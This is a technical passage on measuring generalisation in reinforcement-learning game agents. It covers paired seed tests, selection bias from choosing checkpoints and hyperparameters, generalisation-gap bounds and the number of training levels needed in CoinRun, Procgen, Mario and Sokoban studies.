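If the policies were equally good, each of the 260 disagreements would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a z at least this far from zero would come up about 1.3% of the time. If A and B had won the same numbers of games on two separate sets of 2,000 seeds, z would be 1.4, and a value at least that far from zero would come up by chance about 16% of the time.

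The formula is unreliable when there are few disagreements. With b = 9 and c = 2, it gives z = 2.1 and a probability of 3.5%. Treating the 11 disagreements as fair coin tosses and counting the possible outcomes gives the exact probability, 6.5%. Duplicate games should count only once here too.

#### SpireZero and AlphaDefect

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues used this method to measure SpireZero's win rates, each on 2,000 seeds not used in training. SpireZero played greedily, with weights averaged over four consecutive checkpoints. At the highest difficulty, it won between 70% and 75% of its games with each of the game's five original characters.

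SpireZero played the seeds that the AlphaDefect team had published, and each game was matched with AlphaDefect's published result. Neither policy used search, in which a program looks ahead before it acts. The comparison covered four characters, with 3,000 seeds for one and 1,000 for each of the others. SpireZero was ahead by about six points with two characters and level with AlphaDefect on the other two.

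A six-point lead on 1,000 seeds is clear even in the worst case, where the two policies' results are unrelated, because z would still be about 3. A finding that the policies are level on 1,000 seeds is weaker, because in the same worst case the true difference could be nearly four points either way.

Wang and colleagues ran their own paired tests on a single machine so that each seed would give the same game. They could not do this with results from another team's computers. If a seed gave different games on the two systems, comparing the averages would still be fair, but the pairing would add nothing.

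#### When the games diverge

Two policies on the same seed start in the same position, but their games diverge once they act differently. Using separate random-number streams for different kinds of event reduces this problem but can't remove it, because policies that have collected different cards will enter the same later fight with different chances of winning.

Even nearly identical policies can get different results on the same seed. Chen and colleagues found that two checkpoints fewer than 50 training updates apart had different results on 14% of seeds. The games usually diverged in an early fight, at a decision where the two best actions were almost tied. Fifteen checkpoints with similar average win rates all had the same result on only 217 of 1,000 seeds.

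If two policies each won 73% of their games independently, they would disagree on 39% of seeds. An experimenter needs about 2,700 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference when the policies disagree on 14% of seeds, and about 7,700 when they disagree on 39%. At 39%, pairing is no better than using separate seeds, but it is rarely worse, so there is little reason not to pair.

### Selection as a leak

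Training usually produces many checkpoints. Suppose an experimenter tests 20 of them, each with a true win rate of 50%, and reports the best result. On average, the highest of 20 independent results is 1.87 standard errors above the true value. With 100 seeds per checkpoint, one standard error is 5 percentage points, so the reported win rate is on average about 9 points too high.

| Checkpoints compared | Excess on 100 seeds | Excess on 2,000 seeds |
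|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 2.8 points |

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score leaks information about the test games into the choice of policy, even though no training game used a test seed. The resulting overestimate of the win rate is smaller when the checkpoints play the same seeds and tend to win the same ones. If two checkpoints each win 73% of their games and get different results on 14% of the seeds, the overestimate is about 60% of what it would be if their results were independent.

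The remedy is to choose a policy on the validation seeds and then play the test seeds once, with that policy only. An experimenter can also avoid choosing by deciding in advance to test the last checkpoint, or an average of the last few. The experimenter should also fix the number of games beforehand. Someone who checks the results at five points during a test, and stops as soon as a difference looks significant at the 5% level, will find a difference about 14% of the time even when none exists.

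Chen and colleagues used some of their test seeds to choose networks or search settings, so they repeated the tests on 1,000 new seeds after making all their choices. Without search, the scores of the three networks affected hardly changed, going from 74.1% to 74.9%, from 71.3% to 71.2%, and from 62.2% to 62.5%. The last network scored 60.4% on a longer list of 3,000 new seeds. Its gain from search fell from 5.8 points to 4.2, as would be expected if selection had inflated it, but another network's gain rose from 3.1 points to 5.6. Because each choice was based on 1,000 to 3,000 seeds, selection was unlikely to inflate the results much.

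A small set of games can be enough for a first screening. In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) ran a few policies through a large pool of test cases, then searched for a handful of weighted cases that best reproduced the full scores. They used the method on poker data and a racing simulator. Cases picked this way aren't a random sample, so the usual error margins don't apply to their average, and the policy that wins the screening still needs a test on fresh seeds.

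#### Tuning the learner

The same leak arises when experimenters tune hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm, such as the size of its updates. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned learners on a few seeds, then used the best settings to train and score them on ten others. Each new seed meant a new training run, so the settings could fit chance events in training as well as in the game.

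One of the tasks Eimer and colleagues used was Acrobot, in which the learner has to swing up a two-jointed arm and a lower score is better. With five tuning seeds, one search method found settings that scored 79 on those seeds and 465 on new ones. Simple random search with three tuning seeds did far better on new seeds, scoring 99, compared with 88 on its tuning seeds. Using more tuning seeds didn't reliably help, partly because it made the search harder. Eimer and colleagues recommended using separate seeds for tuning and testing and reporting both sets, which few papers did at the time.

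Later work supports them. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on some environments and evaluated them with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more when the settings were chosen using three seeds than when they were chosen using 100, so a large final test doesn't make up for a poor choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) treats this as part of a wider problem in machine learning, where repeated use of the same validation data makes the chosen settings look too good. The XLand-MiniGrid audit followed the advice and tuned its learning rates on three training-run seeds reserved for that purpose.

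### What two held-out seeds can show

Games played by language models are expensive, and experimenters often run very few. *DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improved a language model's harness, the program that presents the game to the model and carries out its actions, without changing the model's weights. A second model rewrote the harness using earlier games and recordings of human play. One of the test games was Balatro, a card game based on poker hands.

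The study used three Balatro seeds for development and held out two. In the final test, the model played each seed three times with each harness. On the held-out seeds, it completed two of six games with the original harness and four of six with the new one (reported as 33% and 67%). If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 57% of the time. But they are not independent, because they come from only two seeds. If the two harnesses were equally good, the new one would still do better on both seeds about one time in four.

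Che and colleagues report a significant improvement (p = 0.023) in how far the model got. That test pools all five seeds, including the three they had used to select the harness. It compares the harnesses within each seed, so it tests whether the improvement on those five seeds could be due to the model's own randomness, not whether the harness would do as well on others. They also state that the test covers only one run of the search for a better harness.

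The results for Slay the Spire 2 are stronger. On two held-out seeds, the model cleared the first act in all six games with the new harness and in one of six with the original. The model's randomness is unlikely to explain a difference that large. But because only two seeds were tested, how much the harness helps on a typical seed remains uncertain.

The Balatro experiment also produced a clear case of selection by luck. A version of the search without human recordings chose a harness with an added warning about an opponent that disables certain cards. This harness averaged 19.3 rounds on the development seeds, against 17.0 for the original. Che and colleagues then searched 517 of the messages sent to the model and found that, because of a programming error, none of them contained the warning. During the search, each candidate played only one game on each development seed. On the held-out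 seeds, the chosen harness did slightly worse than the original.

Che and colleagues say they played few games as a compromise to limit cost. A Balatro game cost about $2.13, and the development games for one search cost about $128. If the true completion rates were 33% and 67%, playing 32 new seeds once with each harness would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 64 games would cost about $136.

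## What the gap between training and test scores measures

A test produces two average scores, one over the training seeds and one over the test seeds. The difference between them depends on how closely training fitted the policy to the training seeds, and on whether those seeds happened to produce easy or hard games.

### A formal definition

Let s(π, ω) be the score, between 0 and 1, that policy π gets in the game from seed ω. For a policy trained on n seeds, ω<sub>1</sub> to ω<sub>n</sub>, the generalisation gap is

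gap = (s(π, ω<sub>1</sub>) + … + s(π, ω<sub>n</sub>)) ÷ n − E[s(π, ω)]

The last term is the policy's expected score, which is its average over every seed the program could draw.

If the policy makes no random choices, an experimenter can find the first term exactly by replaying the training games. The second term usually covers too many games to play, so the experimenter estimates it with the average score on a set of test seeds. The estimate is right on average because the test seeds had no influence on the policy. The measured gap has the same standard error as this estimate, since the first term is exact.

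Measuring the gap precisely therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from overfitting and how much from an unusual training night. In the blackjack study by Lakhani and Pienaar, for example, the scores on 10,000 test nights had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, so the gap is known to within about 0.06 points, provided that the nights don't share shoes.

### Why a search inflates the training score

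A policy's training average is its expected score plus luck, which is how well the training games happened to suit it. If the policy is chosen before the seeds are drawn, its luck averages zero. But training searches through many policies and keeps one with a high training average, and we can't tell from that average alone how much is skill and how much is luck.

In the four-card guessing game, there are 24 possible lists of guesses. Each averages exactly 1 point over all decks, so any difference between their training scores is luck. A search that tries all 24 on a single training deck finds one that scores 4. The best list averages 2.5 points on two training decks, about 1.6 on ten, and about 1.2 on 100. On new decks, each of these lists averages 1.

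When candidates differ in skill as well as in luck on the training seeds, the search selects for both. The winner is then usually a good policy, but its training score is higher than its skill alone would produce.

### A bound for a fixed list of policies

How large the gap can get has a simple answer when the search chooses from a list of M policies fixed before the training seeds are drawn.

For a single policy on the list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the luck. The chance that the average over n independent seeds exceeds the expected score by ε or more is at most

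e<sup>−2nε²</sup>

The chance that this happens to at least one of the M policies is at most the sum of their separate chances, or M × e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(M/δ) ÷ (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy on the list has a gap larger than ε. The search can then pick any of them, by any method, and the limit still holds. For δ = 0.05, the limits are:

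| Policies on the list | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds | 10,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Selecting from a million candidate policies using 100 training seeds could produce a gap of up to 0.29 between training and test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap that large would make the training score a poor guide to the test score. With 10,000 training seeds, the limit falls to 0.03.

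The first row also applies to test seeds. Because the policy is final before the test begins, M is 1, and 1,000 test seeds are enough to keep the test average no more than about 0.04 above the expected score. If the experimenter picks the best of 20 checkpoints on those seeds, M is 20 and the limit rises to 0.055.

The bound covers the worst case, so real gaps are often much smaller. For the 24 lists of guesses on 100 decks, the bound is 0.70 points out of 4, while the typical gap is about 0.2.

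### Which policies count

M has to count every policy the search could have reached, not just those it tried. Suppose a program reads the deck from seed 8 and writes down the matching list of guesses. It has tried only one policy, but that policy's gap is 3 points out of 4. Each of the 24 possible training decks would have led the program to write a different list, so M is 24.

In most training, a learner adjusts its policy after seeing the results of earlier games, so different training seeds would have led it to different policies. Lakhani and Pienaar used a genetic algorithm, which keeps 100 candidates and repeatedly combines and mutates the better ones. After 1,000 generations it has tried about 100,000 policies, but M must be larger than that because each generation depends on the scores of the previous one. Their random search drew 100,000 candidates without looking at any scores, so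 M is 100,000 for that method.

For a neural network, M is the number of different settings its weights can take. Lakhani and Pienaar's drone controllers have only 27 adjustable numbers, 26 of which are weights and biases. If each number takes up 32 bits, a controller has 2<sup>864</sup> possible settings, or about 10<sup>260</sup>. The bound then requires about 30,000 training layouts to keep the gap below 0.1, but Lakhani and Pienaar trained each controller on one. A network with millions of weights would need far more layouts than any practical training set contains. Such a network may still avoid overfitting, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

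The number of seeds, n, also needs care, because the bound assumes independent games. A blackjack night has one starting seed but 1,000 hands, and its standard deviation of 3.1 points is about what 1,000 independent hands would produce. The 100 drones in a layout, however, all face the same obstacles. One controller got an average of 25 drones through each new layout. If the drones' outcomes were independent, between 16 and 34 would have made it through nearly every layout, but the median was only 14. For the drones, n is therefore much closer to 1 than to 100 per layout.

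### Fixing the random numbers in advance

The bound treats the training seeds as a fixed sample on which every policy has a definite score. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, turned this idea into a training method. Their simulator takes its random numbers as input rather than generating them. For example, if a move leads to one position with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the simulator takes the next number between 0 and 1 and picks the first position if the number is at most 1/3. A starting position and a list of such numbers make up a scenario. A policy always plays the same game in a given scenario.

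The method draws a set of scenarios once and scores every candidate policy on all of them, which amounts to training on a fixed list of seeds. A policy's average score is then the same each time it is evaluated, so standard optimization methods can search for the policy that maximizes it.

In PEGASUS, each step of the game uses its own random numbers, so the tenth step uses the same ones whatever the policy did before. In many card simulators, by contrast, a player who takes an extra card changes every card dealt afterward. The finite bound holds in both cases because the policy and the seed together determine the score.

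Ng and Jordan also proved a guarantee for classes with infinitely many policies. For games with two actions, it replaces the number of policies with the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of positions for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The class of policies that store a separate action for every position has a VC dimension equal to the number of positions, while a class of simple rules with a few adjustable numbers can have a very low one. The number of scenarios needed grows only polynomially with the VC dimension, the precision required and how far ahead rewards matter, and doesn't depend on how many positions the game has or how complex its rules are. With infinitely many actions, such as steering angles, a simple class of policies is no longer enough for the guarantee.

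Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, used the same device to study the gap. A program that learns to label photographs has a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning a new policy leads to new positions, so the examples keep changing. If the program draws all the random numbers before the game starts, the policy affects the score but not the sample, and much of the theory of learning from fixed examples applies. Wang and colleagues call problems that allow this "reparameterizable".

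Their bound for a finite list uses 2M instead of M because it covers scores that are too low as well as too high. For a million policies and 100 seeds, this raises the limit only from 0.290 to 0.296. For infinite classes, their bounds depend on smoothness, meaning how much a small change in a position or action can change what follows, so they suit robots and other physical systems better than card games, where a single card can turn a win into a loss.

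Wang and colleagues also divide the gap into intrinsic error, which comes from training on a limited sample, and external error, which comes from testing on games drawn from a different distribution. A test on new seeds under the same rules should have only intrinsic error. Wang and colleagues classify the gap in CoinRun as mostly external because training used a limited number of levels and testing used a different number. If each level counts as one random draw, as in the definition above, the same gap is intrinsic. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to tests that add visual distractions, where external error matters most.

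### Near-perfect training scores

In Lakhani and Pienaar's drone task, each game releases 100 drones near the center of a ring of 50 moving obstacles, and the score is the number that reach the edge. They ran the genetic algorithm 20 times, using two controller designs and either a weak penalty on large weights or none. All 20 controllers scored between 98 and 100 on the training layout.

Two controllers with training scores of 100 and 99 averaged 88 and 25, respectively, on 1,000 new layouts. Both have the same design and receive a single number, which rises as obstacles get closer. The search also chooses a radius for each controller. The controller adds up all obstacles within that radius, or uses only the nearest one if there are none inside it. A drone crashes when it comes within 0.05 of an obstacle, so with a radius below 0.05 it always responds to the nearest obstacle alone.

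Ten of the 20 controllers have this design. The five with a radius below 0.05 averaged between 60 and 88 on new layouts, and the other five between 25 and 37. All ten scored almost equally well on the training layout, so those scores provided almost no basis for selecting a smaller radius during the search.

#### Tic-tac-toe and a filtered test set

In the tic-tac-toe task, the policy moves first against an opponent that plays at random. With a weak penalty, the genetic algorithm found six policies that won 97% to 99% of their 100 training games but 62% to 84% of their test games. A player that chose its moves at random won 57%.

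These gaps are probably larger than the formal gap. For the random search, with 100,000 candidates and 100 training games, the bound on the gap is 27 percentage points. One of its policies fell 34 points, from 97% on the training games to 63% on the test games. If both sets of games came from the same distribution, a gap that large would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of occurring.

The likely reason is how Lakhani and Pienaar chose the test games. They describe cycling through seeds until they had 10,000 games in which the opponent's sequence of moves differed from that in every training game and every other test game. That can't be exactly what happened, because their policy always makes the same move in the same position, which leaves the opponent at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 possible sequences. They may have compared something other than the moves on the board.

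Filtering out test games that overlap with the training games makes the test harder than a fresh draw. The policy can win before the opponent's third move, and the opponent has only 48 ways to make its first two. On average, 100 training games cover about 88% of those 48, so a strict filter would exclude most quick wins from the test. This adds what Wang and colleagues call external error.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't need test seeds, because a program can calculate the expected score exactly. It plays out every possible sequence of moves, at most 384 of them, and weights each result by its probability.

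### Lucky and unlucky training nights

A policy that wasn't fitted to the training seeds can show whether those seeds were unusual. Lakhani and Pienaar tested several such baselines on their blackjack task, including Basic Strategy, a published table of the recommended action for each hand. It returned −4.25% of the money staked on the training night and averaged −0.67% on the test nights. Since Basic Strategy wasn't fitted to the training night, the difference of 3.58 points is due to luck.

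The learned player, trained without a penalty on its weights, returned −0.15% on the training night and −5.51% on the test nights. Its raw gap is 5.36 points. But if the training night cost it as much as it cost Basic Strategy, fitting must have made up for that too:

corrected gap = 5.36 + 3.58 = 8.94 points

Other baselines give very different corrections. S17 follows the dealer's rule: it draws until it reaches 17 or more, then stands. H17 does the same, but also draws on a 17 that includes an ace counted as 11.

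| Baseline | Training night | Test nights | Baseline's gap | Learned player's corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Strategy | −4.25% | −0.67% | −3.6 | 8.9 |
| S17 | −11.05% | −5.32% | −5.7 | 11.1 |
| H17 | −12.35% | −5.01% | −7.3 | 12.7 |
| Stands or draws at random | −27.35% | −29.64% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Chooses any action at random | −37.85% | −41.88% | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The corrections differ because a night's luck affects players differently. A run of high cards hurts a player who draws and helps one who stands. In a later experiment, two of Lakhani and Pienaar's searches produced a player that always stands. On the training night, it did 1.2 points better than on the test nights, while S17 did 5.7 points worse. Once two players make different choices, they also receive different cards for the rest of the shoe. The random players' choices add more luck, which an experimenter could average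 out by replaying the training night many times.

The best baseline is therefore one that plays like the learned policy. Lakhani and Pienaar found that their more successful learned players resembled S17, which suggests a corrected gap closer to 11 points than to 9.

Subtracting a baseline can also make the estimate worse. If σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> are the standard deviations of the policy's and the baseline's results from night to night, and ρ is the correlation between them, the correction reduces the noise only if

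ρ > σ<sub>B</sub> ÷ (2σ<sub>A</sub>)

For the learned player and Basic Strategy, the correlation has to be above 0.57. The experimenter can measure it by running both on the same test nights. A safer method is to subtract only a fraction of the baseline's gap, equal to ρ × σ<sub>A</sub> ÷ σ<sub>B</sub>. With a correlation of 0.5, this fraction is 0.44 and the corrected gap is 6.9 points. Lakhani and Pienaar don't report the correlations, so 8.9 is a rough figure. Training on many nights would reduce the problem, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out.

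#### Learning to bet

In a second blackjack task, Basic Strategy played the hands and a network chose each bet, from 1 to 10 units, using information about the cards still in the shoe. Without a penalty on its weights, the network returned +14.6% on the training night and −1.0% on the test nights, which was worse than the −0.7% from random bets.

Card counters bet more when many tens and aces remain, since these cards favor the player. One sound rule of this kind roughly broke even on the test nights, at +0.05%, but lost 4.5% on the training night, when a useless rule looked excellent.

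The betting network has a raw gap of 15.6 points. The gap is 15.1 points when corrected with random bets and 20.1 when corrected with the card-counting rule. It is large under either correction, so the choice of baseline hardly matters here.

### Misreadings of the gap

A smaller gap between training and test scores does not necessarily mean a better policy, though people sometimes read it that way. Four of Lakhani and Pienaar's drone controllers show the problem. The genetic algorithm found the first without a penalty on its weights, and random search found the other three with stronger penalties.

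| Controller | Training layout | New layouts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| B | 70 | 19 | 51 |
| C | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 19 | −11 |

A policy can have a small gap even if it scores poorly on both training and test layouts. Controller C has a gap of only 2, but four out of five drones fail on both. Its scores are close because it learned little that could fail to transfer. A policy that ignores the game entirely has an expected gap of zero.

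**A negative gap.** Controller D did better on new layouts than on its training layout because the training layout suited it badly, not because it has a special talent for unfamiliar ones. A negative gap also doesn't rule out overfitting. One betting network trained with a moderate penalty returned −2.2% on the training night and −0.5% on the test nights, a gap of −1.7 points. The card-counting rule had a gap of −4.5 points on the same nights, so the network's gap relative to that rule is +2.8 points.

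A policy can have the best test score and still have a large gap. Controller A has a larger gap than C or D, yet it gets more than four times as many drones through a new layout. The tic-tac-toe policy with the best test result won 99% of its games in training and 84% in testing, while one trained with a very strong penalty went from 44% to 48%. Choosing the policy with the smaller gap would mean choosing one that loses or draws about half its games.

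Controllers B, C and D are about equally good on new layouts, although their gaps range from 51 to −11. The gaps differ because of how well each controller happened to do on a single training layout. Someone choosing a controller needs only the scores on new layouts, ideally from validation seeds if there are many candidates.

The gap between training and test scores is useful for deciding what to change. When a policy does well in training and badly on new seeds, as controller B does, the training set is probably too small for the range of policies the search can reach, and more training seeds or a stronger penalty may help. Controller C does badly even on its training layout, so more layouts are unlikely to help until the search can find a policy that handles that one. This may take a weaker penalty, a larger network or a longer search.

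## How many training environments are needed to close the gap

In published experiments, the number of training environments needed to nearly close the gap ranges from about five, for a simulated arm that throws a ball, to about 64,000, for a policy that explores mazes. The number depends on the game, the network and the length of training. Researchers measure it by training the same kind of network on different numbers of environments and testing each policy on unseen seeds. Most of the detailed counts date from 2018 to 2020 and come from networks small by today's standards.

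### Robot arms and small mazes in 2018

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained policies on 1 to 100 seeds and tested each policy on 100 seeds. In one task, Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball at a box, and the seed sets the box's position. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Training seeds | Average score on test seeds |
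|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 |
| 2 | −74.6 |
| 5 | −52.8 |
| 10 | −53.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 |

Almost all the improvement came with the first five seeds. In a harder version, where the policy was told which of five randomly placed boxes to hit, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds. The form of the input mattered too. Policies that balanced a pole on a cart showed no overfitting when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but they did when they received images of the screen. In another task, where the policy uncovered a picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and guessed the digit, a gap remained with 10,000 training pictures.

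Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also randomised the rewards to expose memorisation. In the pole-balancing task, they divided the range of pole angles into three bands and, in some of them, multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers, so a policy could learn them only by memorising. With one training seed, the policy learned the altered rewards. With 100, the network could not memorise them all and followed the original reward instead, except when all three bands had altered rewards. The limit depends on the network. In the digit task, a larger network perfectly memorised random labels for 10,000 pictures.

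In their maze study of the same year, Zhang and colleagues compared three networks trained on sets of 10 to 10,000 mazes. One was fully connected, and the other two were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. All three reached the maximum score of 2.1 on their training mazes regardless of the size of the set, but their scores on unseen mazes differed widely.

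| Training mazes | Fully connected | Convolutional | Larger convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The convolutional networks needed about a tenth as many mazes as the fully connected one to reach a similar score. A prize in these mazes is worth the same wherever it lies, and convolutional filters suit that rule because they are shared across positions. When the prizes had random signs, so only memorisation could raise the score, the larger convolutional network scored 1.6 on 10,000 training mazes and the smaller one 1.2. The larger network could therefore memorise more, but on ordinary mazes it generalised about as well as the smaller one or better, so the capacity to memorise doesn't by itself determine how many mazes a network needs.

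### CoinRun and RandomMazes

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun policies under nine conditions. Eight used fixed training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth used a randomly seeded level for every episode. They trained every policy for 256 million steps, tested it over 10,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They compared the three-layer network from the 2015 DQN work with a deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

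| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, unseen | Deeper, training | Deeper, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Fresh level each time | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better on unseen levels than the three-layer network. With more training levels it did better, and its generalization gap fell below 2 points at 4,000 levels, while the three-layer network needed 16,000. Both numbers are far below what the worst-case theoretical bound would require for networks of this size.

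The policies trained on small sets of levels had many chances to memorise them. Cobbe and colleagues report that an episode lasts about 100 steps on average, so 256 million training steps amount to about 2.6 million episodes. A policy trained on 100 levels plays each one about 26,000 times, and a policy trained on 16,000 levels plays each one about 160 times.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting while keeping the number of training levels at 500. They tested a penalty on large weights, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network), and covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. Each improved scores on unseen levels. Combining the penalty, batch normalisation and rectangles worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, so they may all address much the same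 problem. An even larger network, with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice the width, also did better, but further increases in size brought diminishing returns.

Mazes needed many more training levels. In RandomMazes, the policy has to find the goal in a maze of up to 25 × 25 cells while seeing only the 9 × 9 patch around it. Its network has memory to track where it has been.

| Training mazes | Training score | Unseen mazes | Gap |
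|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.2 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 5.6 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the gap as still sizeable after training on 20,000 mazes. On CoinRun, an agent with the same deeper design but no memory needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap within 2 points. The researchers suggest that having to memorise and recall past experience makes generalising harder, but they didn't isolate the cause.

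### Procgen and rising training scores

By 2020, Cobbe and colleagues had extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games. They trained policies on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four runs of 200 million steps for each set. Policies strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Some games had small gaps only because the policies did badly on both training and unseen levels.

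In many games, the training score rose once the set passed a certain size. This is surprising, because fitting more examples is usually harder. A program that learns to label photographs tends to score lower on its training photographs as their number grows. CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over a large level, had already shown the effect in 2018:

| Training levels | Training score | Unseen levels |
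|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Fresh level each time | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Up to 1,600 levels, the training score falls because the policy has more to memorise. Beyond that, skills learned on one level increasingly help on others, including other training levels, and the score rises again. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which easy generated levels prepare the policy for hard ones.

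Suppose a level has ten gaps to jump, with a coin after the last, and random play clears each gap one time in 20. A policy playing at random would reach the coin about once in ten trillion attempts, so it would get no reward to learn from. If the training set also contains levels with one or two gaps, the policy can learn to jump there. Once it clears each gap 90% of the time, it finishes the ten-gap level in 35% of attempts.

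Procgen provides direct evidence that exploration can be the obstacle. Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level in each of eight games and trained on it alone. The policies averaged a return of zero after 200 million steps, although the same method made progress on varied levels.

The CoinRun-Platforms results also show that adding levels can still help after the gap has closed. The gap is gone by 25,600 training levels, but the score on unseen levels is 30% higher when every episode uses a new level. These policies were still learning after two billion steps. With a new level every episode, the score plateaued at about 20 after six billion steps.

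#### A fixed sequence of levels

A large supply of levels doesn't help if the policy rarely reaches most of them. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, using the easy setting. Every episode began on the same level, finishing a level led to the next one, and any failure ended the episode. An episode could continue through any number of levels, but the policies rarely got past the 20th in any game.

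In most games the policies became competent on the first several levels, so the training curves rose as if the policies were learning to play. Cobbe and colleagues then tested the policies on random sequences of levels and found that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

When levels come in a fixed order and an episode ends at the first failure, a policy trains mostly on the early levels. If it finishes each level with probability 0.8, it reaches the 20th in about 1.4% of episodes, and the first three levels make up about half of all the levels it plays. Experimenters should therefore count how often a policy plays each level, as well as how many levels are available.

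### Results from 2025 and 2026

#### Mario with up to 50,000 levels

The closest recent counterpart to the CoinRun experiment uses Super Mario Bros. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained policies on sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They rewarded all policies for progress and wins. "Killer" policies also received a reward for defeating enemies, and "collector" policies for picking up coins and other items, while "runner" policies received no extra reward.

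| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The runner had nearly stopped improving at 10,000 training levels, while the collector was still gaining. The killer got worse at 50,000 levels. All the policies trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on more levels played each one less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies may take more practice per level, but they didn't test this by training for longer.

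These percentages count a level as won if the policy finished it at least once in ten attempts. A runner with a 10% chance of winning each level on any attempt would also score about 65%, so the runner's true average win rate per attempt could be anywhere between 10% and 65%. The study reports no scores on the training levels, so it can't show whether the gap closed. All the test levels had more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, so they aren't a plain random sample from the generator.

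#### Newer work on Procgen

Researchers still commonly use Procgen's original training limits of 200 easy levels or 500 hard ones. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, kept those limits and varied network width and image resolution. They compared the IMPALA network with Impoola, a variant that averages each visual feature over the whole image before the final layers. At the best width and resolution for each, Impoola scored 28% higher. A better design can therefore raise scores without adding training levels, but the study doesn't show how many levels either network would need to close its gap.

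Longer training on a small set can also widen the gap. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained policies on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem, policies trained for 8 million steps averaged 2.88 on the unseen levels, no better than random play (3.15). Policies trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on the training levels, where random play averaged 3.54, but did no better on unseen levels than the policies trained for 8 million. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time.

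#### Language models trained on generated games

Language models can also learn games by reinforcement learning. The model reads a description of the position and chooses a move, and training makes successful choices more likely. Recent studies train models on thousands to a million games, and in many of them the model plays each game only a few times.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) describes a model with seven billion parameters trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The training set had 10,591 boards. Reinforcement learning ran for 75 rounds of 128 boards each, or 9,600 boards in total, which is less than one pass through the set. The model attempted each board eight times within a round. The test used 500 other boards. Before reinforcement learning, the model had studied 86,792 worked examples, and any boards in those also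 count as training boards.

In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on smaller Sokoban boards. Each of the 300 training rounds sampled 16 boards, so training used at most 4,800 distinct boards, again with eight attempts at each. The best version solved 44.5% of the test boards.

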